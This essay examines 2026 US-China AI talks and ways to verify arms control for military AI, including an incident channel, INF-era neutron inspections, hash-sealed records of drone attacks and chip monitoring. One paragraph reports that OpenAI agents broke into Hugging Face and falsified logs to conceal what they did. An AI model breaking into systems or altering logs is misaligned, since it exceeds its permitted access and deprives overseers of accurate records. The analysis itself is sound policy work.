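After Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the dialogue was to meet by November. The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about dangerous AI incidents. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

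VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* collects expert views on what the channel would need. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks an AI agent breaking into computers in either country would be a likely trigger. Each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and probably hire technical staff to run the channel. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects them to focus on serious harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson wants both leaders to be told quickly about any incident that affects nuclear command.

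As of 17 November, public statements had not established who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). It is also unclear whether the November session took place.

Even a well-staffed channel can pass on only what the sender knows. According to VOA, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to conceal their activity by falsifying logs. A government relying on such logs could assure the other side, in good faith but wrongly, that its systems had done nothing. Engineers would need to keep records that the AI can't alter. After a military incident, a ministry may also prefer to stay silent rather than reveal that a secret system exists.

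Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

The first of these two rules, taken literally, would prohibit the Phalanx gun's automatic mode, while the second would allow it unless shooting down a missile counts as a major action. "Involved" is also ambiguous, because a commander who launches an autonomous drone is involved in its attack. Engineers can't test whether a system complies until the governments define these words.

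None of the written statements released after the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) says Xi called for AI to remain under human control, but doesn't mention military decisions. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that by late November neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

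Vladimir Putin joined Donald Trump and Xi Jinping for a summit in Shenzhen. The three leaders promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Kang reported in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* that Xi also proposed a crisis-communication mechanism among the three powers.

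Talks between the American and Chinese militaries are more likely to produce rules that engineers can use. Officials discussed crisis communications in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and a maritime working group met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to discuss unsafe encounters. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that the two sides were also working on a memorandum to prevent accidents, but that differing views within the American administration had slowed it. A clause on uncrewed vessels and aircraft would make that memorandum a first version of the incidents agreement that Horowitz and Scharre proposed.

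## Verifying that states keep to an agreement

Under the incidents agreement that Horowitz and Scharre proposed, each navy could see whether the other's vessel turned in the declared direction. But most promises about military AI concern software, which outsiders can't see. An American commission on AI and national security called arms control for AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable". Jürgen Altmann, a German physicist who studies disarmament, quotes that judgement in *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) and partly disputes it. He accepts that inspectors can't establish in advance that a drone can't attack by itself, but he thinks they could check afterwards whether a person ordered each attack.

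### The same drone after an update

About 40 countries own armed uncrewed aircraft, and a remote operator usually chooses the targets. If a treaty allowed these aircraft but banned any that select their own targets, a legal drone and an illegal one could have the same airframe, camera and warhead. The legal drone's computer would mark a vehicle and wait for a command, while the illegal drone's would mark it and attack without waiting. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, warned that converting one into the other could be as simple as throwing a software switch.

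Inspectors could ask to read the code, but armies would find this far too intrusive. Even if an army agreed, it could install a different version as soon as the inspectors left. Lamberth and Scharre point out in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that updating software is much quicker than building another missile or enrichment plant. An annual inspection would therefore show only what software an army's drones were running on the day of the inspection.

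A device on each weapon could alert inspectors whenever the software changes. This could backfire if an army installed a routine improvement just before a conflict, because its rival might take the alert as proof of cheating. Alternatively, the permitted code could be put into hardware that nobody can rewrite. But the treaty would then prevent safety repairs, such as retraining a classifier that turned out to mistake farm trucks for targets. A compromise would be to lock only the code that makes the weapon wait for the operator's command. Engineers would have to show that no other software could bypass it.

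### How inspectors told two missiles apart

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 dealt with a similar problem. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, including the Soviet SS-20. The longer-range SS-25 remained legal, and the Soviet Union planned to convert some SS-20 bases to house it. The SS-25 travelled in a sealed canister, and American negotiators worried that a canister might conceal an SS-20.

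The SS-20 missile carried three nuclear warheads and the SS-25 only one. Warheads emit neutrons, which an instrument can detect from outside the missile's canister. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* describes how inspectors used these emissions to tell the two missiles apart. In the summer of 1989, an American team measured both types at Soviet bases, and its Soviet escorts confirmed the readings. At later inspections, a missile passed if its reading was within 50% of the benchmark. Otherwise, the Soviet side had to open the canister. The inspectors could also choose one canister at random to be opened, whatever the readings were.

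If three warheads emit about three times as many neutrons as one, even a crude measurement could distinguish an SS-20 missile, which carries three, from an SS-25, which carries one. The measurement also revealed little about the warheads' design. No comparable measurement exists for autonomy, because a drone looks and weighs the same whichever program it runs.

The treaty also shows how negotiators can avoid a question they can't easily answer. It banned whole classes of missile, so for most purposes inspectors didn't need to know whether a particular missile carried a nuclear warhead. According to *Radiation detection in treaty verification*, a paper from Sandia National Laboratories, the neutron readings were the only part of the treaty's verification system that dealt with nuclear components.

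### When arms control has held

Lamberth and Scharre argue that arms control succeeds when states want it and can make it work. Whether states want it depends on a weapon's military value, how horrible they consider it, and whether they fear that an enemy will retaliate in kind. Making it work is easier if the rule is clear, armies can avoid breaking it by accident, each side can check the other, and few countries need to agree. Lamberth and Scharre find that an agreement's legal status matters little.

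The bombing of cities in the Second World War shows how a mistake can end restraint in the use of a valuable weapon. Germany and Britain both began by attacking only military targets. In August 1940, German bombers flew off course and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and Hitler responded with the Blitz.

Bans on poison gas have a better record, though the first one failed. Before the First World War, states outlawed only gas released from projectiles, so Germany released it from canisters at Ypres in 1915. The simpler Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned all use of gas in war. It had no inspectors, and Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared that they would no longer be bound if an enemy broke it. Nazi Germany murdered people with gas on a vast scale but, as CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) notes, never used it against powers that could retaliate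 in kind.

The table applies these conditions to three possible rules for AI.

| Condition | Ban on autonomous weapons that target people | Human decision in nuclear use | Minimum testing standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military value of what states give up | Possibly high in infantry warfare | Low for leaders who want to keep control | The time that testing takes |
| Perceived horror | High | Extreme | Low |
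| Clarity | Good if the target profile decides | Good for the launch order, poor for the advice behind it | Poor until states agree on numbers |
| Ability to comply | Good | Good | Uncertain, because an army may miss the standard without knowing |
| Ability to verify | Poor, because an update can add a new target profile | Very poor, because outsiders can't observe nuclear command | Fair if states open their records |
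| States needed | Many, because small drones are cheap | The nine with nuclear weapons | Two could start |

States may find the nuclear rule the easiest to keep, although it is the hardest to verify. The ban on weapons that target people is as simple as the gas protocol. Delay would make the ban harder to agree on, because armies may come to rely on such weapons.

A treaty that instead allowed these weapons only away from civilians would be more like the rule on bombing cities. A single strike on a misidentified truck could look like a deliberate violation and lead the other side to abandon its own restraint.

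A testing standard would need many detailed provisions. Lamberth and Scharre observe that the complicated American and Soviet missile treaties had two advantages: only two governments had to agree, and the rules governed what they built in peacetime. A testing standard could have both advantages if it began as an agreement between just the United States and China.

### What outsiders could check

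Governments could combine several methods, each of which would catch a different kind of cheating.

| Method | What it could detect | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations | A weapon that appears in photographs or wreckage but not on the list | A false description of the software |
| Observation of exercises | Drones that attack faster than their operators could choose targets | A mode that the army turns off for visitors |
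| Limits on physical features | A forbidden size, range or payload | Autonomy in any weapon within the limits |
| Inspection of test records and safety cases | Missing trials, or results from a different version | Failures that nobody recorded, and later updates |
| Sealed records of attacks | Alterations made after the attack | A false record made at the time |

Under Europe's agreements on conventional forces, governments exchanged photographs of their weapons and, for tanks, the gun's calibre and the vehicle's weight. Altmann proposes that governments declare remotely controlled weapons in the same way, adding each one's size. A declaration proves little by itself, but it commits a state to a description that later evidence can contradict.

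Observers at an exercise can compare the number of attacks with the number of operators. If 10 operators each need 20 seconds to examine and approve a target, they can approve at most 30 attacks a minute. An observer who counts 120 in a minute would have good reason to suspect that software is choosing the targets. Altmann suggests looking for similar signs in combat, such as a swarm that splits into more groups than its operators could plausibly control. But an army that knows about this test can slow its drones while others are watching.

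Gubrud and Altmann also expected large autonomous weapons programmes to be hard to hide, because they need extensive trials. Trials are easier to hide during a war, when an army can test an autonomous mode among thousands of remotely piloted flights.

Limits on physical features are much easier to check. For example, Lamberth and Scharre write that governments that fear swarms of small drones built to kill people could ban all small armed drones instead of only the intelligent ones. Inspectors would then look for weapons and the fittings that hold them. Altmann agrees that a ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles would be best for verification, but he thinks it is too late for one because so many countries own them. Such a ban would also deprive armies of many weapons that raise no concern about autonomy.

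Inspectors would learn more about safety from test records. For the drone in the earlier examples, they could ask for the safety case and the raw video behind its 2,995 failure-free trials. If the army had falsified 30 of the results, and the video exposed any false result, checking 100 trials at random would catch at least one about 64% of the time, and checking 300 about 96% of the time. These checks would miss failed flights that the army had deleted, so the army would have to number every trial in advance and account for each one. Inspectors would also need to confirm that the version in service is the one that passed.

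### Sealed records of each attack

Gubrud (2014), in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, proposes that inspectors check whether a person controlled each attack. They may be able to verify this, whereas they can't prove that a weapon has no autonomous mode. He and Altmann developed the idea for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts who campaign for limits on military robots.

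Their scheme relies on a cryptographic hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. One common method, SHA-256, always produces 64 characters, whether the file is a sentence or an hour of video. Anyone with the file can calculate its code, but nobody can work backwards from the code to recover the video. An attack by a remotely piloted drone would go like this:

1. At 14:03:07 an operator orders a missile launch. The control station saves what the operator saw, a video of the operator's hands, the commands, and codes that identify the operator and the commander. The state keeps this record.
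2. The control station calculates the record's hash. A "glass box", so called because its design is open to everyone, stores the hash with the time of the command.
3. A second glass box on the drone detects the launch and records it at 14:03:09. It also receives the hash from the control station, which shows that the two were in contact.
4. Inspectors from a treaty organisation periodically collect the hashes and times, but not the video.
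5. Months later, the organisation asks for the record, either because of a complaint or as part of a random check. It calculates the hash again and compares the result with the one it holds.

Suppose the army has edited the video to remove an ambulance. Changing even one bit of the file produces a completely different hash, so the organisation would know that the video wasn't the original record. To avoid detection, the army would need a true and a false record with the same hash. The best general method for finding such a pair takes about 2^128 (3.4 × 10^38) attempts. A computer making a billion billion attempts a second would need about 11 trillion years, and the army would have to finish before the glass box stored the hash. Researchers have broken older hash functions by finding flaws in them, so the treaty would need a way to replace its hash function.

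Deleting the record wouldn't help the army much, because the organisation would still have a hash with no matching file. Refusing to hand over the record could itself count as a violation.

A hash can't show that the original record was true. Software could choose the target and send the command while a person pretended to operate the controls. An operator might also approve every target without looking, and the hash would protect that record just as well. Gubrud and Altmann acknowledge that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command. The scheme also wouldn't reveal attacks by drones that the army never registered or fitted with a glass box.

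One-way drones are even harder to verify, because the attack destroys the box on board. Altmann proposes that they send their data to the control station before they strike. But an enemy may jam the link, and the risk of jamming is one of the main reasons armies want autonomy. Missing data could therefore result from either jamming or cheating.

The hashes wouldn't reveal tactics, but the timestamps stored with them would show when and how often a force attacks, so the organisation would have to protect the timestamps.

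The extra equipment would cost little compared with the weapons, because armed forces already record their remote attacks. But 11 years after the first proposal, Altmann wrote that researchers still needed to develop the glass boxes and study systematically how states might cheat.

The scheme could also support a treaty that permits some autonomous weapons, like the one outlined in the expert group's elements. The record would then need to include the commander's limits on area, time and target type, along with a hash of the software. Investigators could use it to check whether a drone had stayed within those limits and which software version it was running.

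### Counting chips

Most recent research on verification concerns the largest AI models, whose developers need thousands of specialised chips. Chips are physical objects, so governments can count them and monitor their use.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that had not been formally peer reviewed, proposes six largely independent layers of evidence for checking that declared uses of AI chips follow the rules and that there are no undeclared uses. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between them, and sensors that measure physical signals such as power use. The others are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. States could start using these last three fairly soon, but the technical layers would probably be open to cheating until engineers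 have made substantial progress.

Other researchers are working on individual parts of the problem. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the link between a data centre and the outside world. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of the electric current a chip draws as test data, with periods of training hidden in what the operator declares to be ordinary use of a finished model.

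For military testing, it matters more whether the model in service is the one that inspectors evaluated. Scher and Thiergart (2024) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that a protected area inside a chip could confirm this without showing the model to either side. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough against a determined government, and they expect most verification methods to need years of development. In the meantime, physical access can often substitute for technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates inspections of data centres as feasible today, but inspections take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring.

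These methods would do little to verify the software in a small weapon. Baker and colleagues cover activities that use thousands of chips for several months. A data centre running 5,000 chips for 90 days provides 10.8 million chip-hours. If an army trained a drone's classifier on eight chips in a week, it would use 1,344 chip-hours, or about one part in 8,000. If the data centre's declared and measured use differed by only 1%, the gap could hide 80 such projects. The army could also do the work on a few unregistered machines.

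Small models also need less computing power over time. Lamberth and Scharre cite a finding that the computing power needed for a given level of image recognition halved every nine months between 2012 and 2021. At that rate, a task that needs 16 chips today would need only one chip three years from now. Running a finished model takes much less power than training it, so monitoring data centres would reveal nothing about a drone that runs a model on its own chip.

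Fujimoto and Benz suggest monitoring computing power only in military projects. They suspect that computing power is more closely related to risk there than in AI generally, but present this as a hypothesis for researchers to test. The hypothesis is more plausible for a large language model that advises a headquarters than for a classifier that picks out trucks. Even with a language model, monitoring is most useful during training, because an army can copy the finished model and adapt it with far less computing power.

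### Secrecy and weak verification

Inspections, like shared test data, risk helping an enemy. Daley (2026) warns in *Proving the Negative* that inspections that provide more assurance also expose more secrets. He recalls the nuclear test ban talks of early 1963, when the United States wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered three.

They resolved the dispute in the summer of 1963 with a treaty that banned only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from a distance. Underground tests remained legal because verifying a ban on them would have required inspectors. Governments could similarly begin with rules about visible behaviour, such as the proposed incidents agreement, though these would leave out much of what makes military AI dangerous.

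Technical methods can reduce this conflict but not remove it. A hash commits a state to a record without revealing it, and disclosing the contents only after several months makes them less useful to an enemy. Inspectors also don't have to catch every violation. One lesson in Panda (2026), *Trust, but P(verify)*, is that good verification avoids worst-case thinking. A single drone with forbidden software would rarely change the outcome of a war, so detecting large violations in time to respond may be enough.

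Some agreements have done without inspectors. Gubrud and Altmann point out that states regularly respect the bans on expanding bullets, blinding lasers and weapons whose fragments X-rays can't detect, although these bans contain no compliance measures. To verify the SALT I and Anti-Ballistic Missile treaties of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union relied on their own intelligence, including satellites. Campaigners monitor compliance with the landmine and cluster munition treaties and publish what they find. Altmann adds that governments have sometimes used doubts about verification as a pretext for rejecting agreements they didn't want.

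But most of these examples involve weapons that armies could easily do without, or missiles and launchers that a satellite could see. The Biological Weapons Convention had neither advantage. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. Autonomous drones are more like biological weapons, because they may be valuable and the forbidden part is easy to hide. A ban on autonomous drones that target people could survive with weak verification if armies found remotely piloted ones good enough. If jamming made remote control impractical, an army would have much more to gain by cheating, and its rivals would have more reason to demand sealed records.
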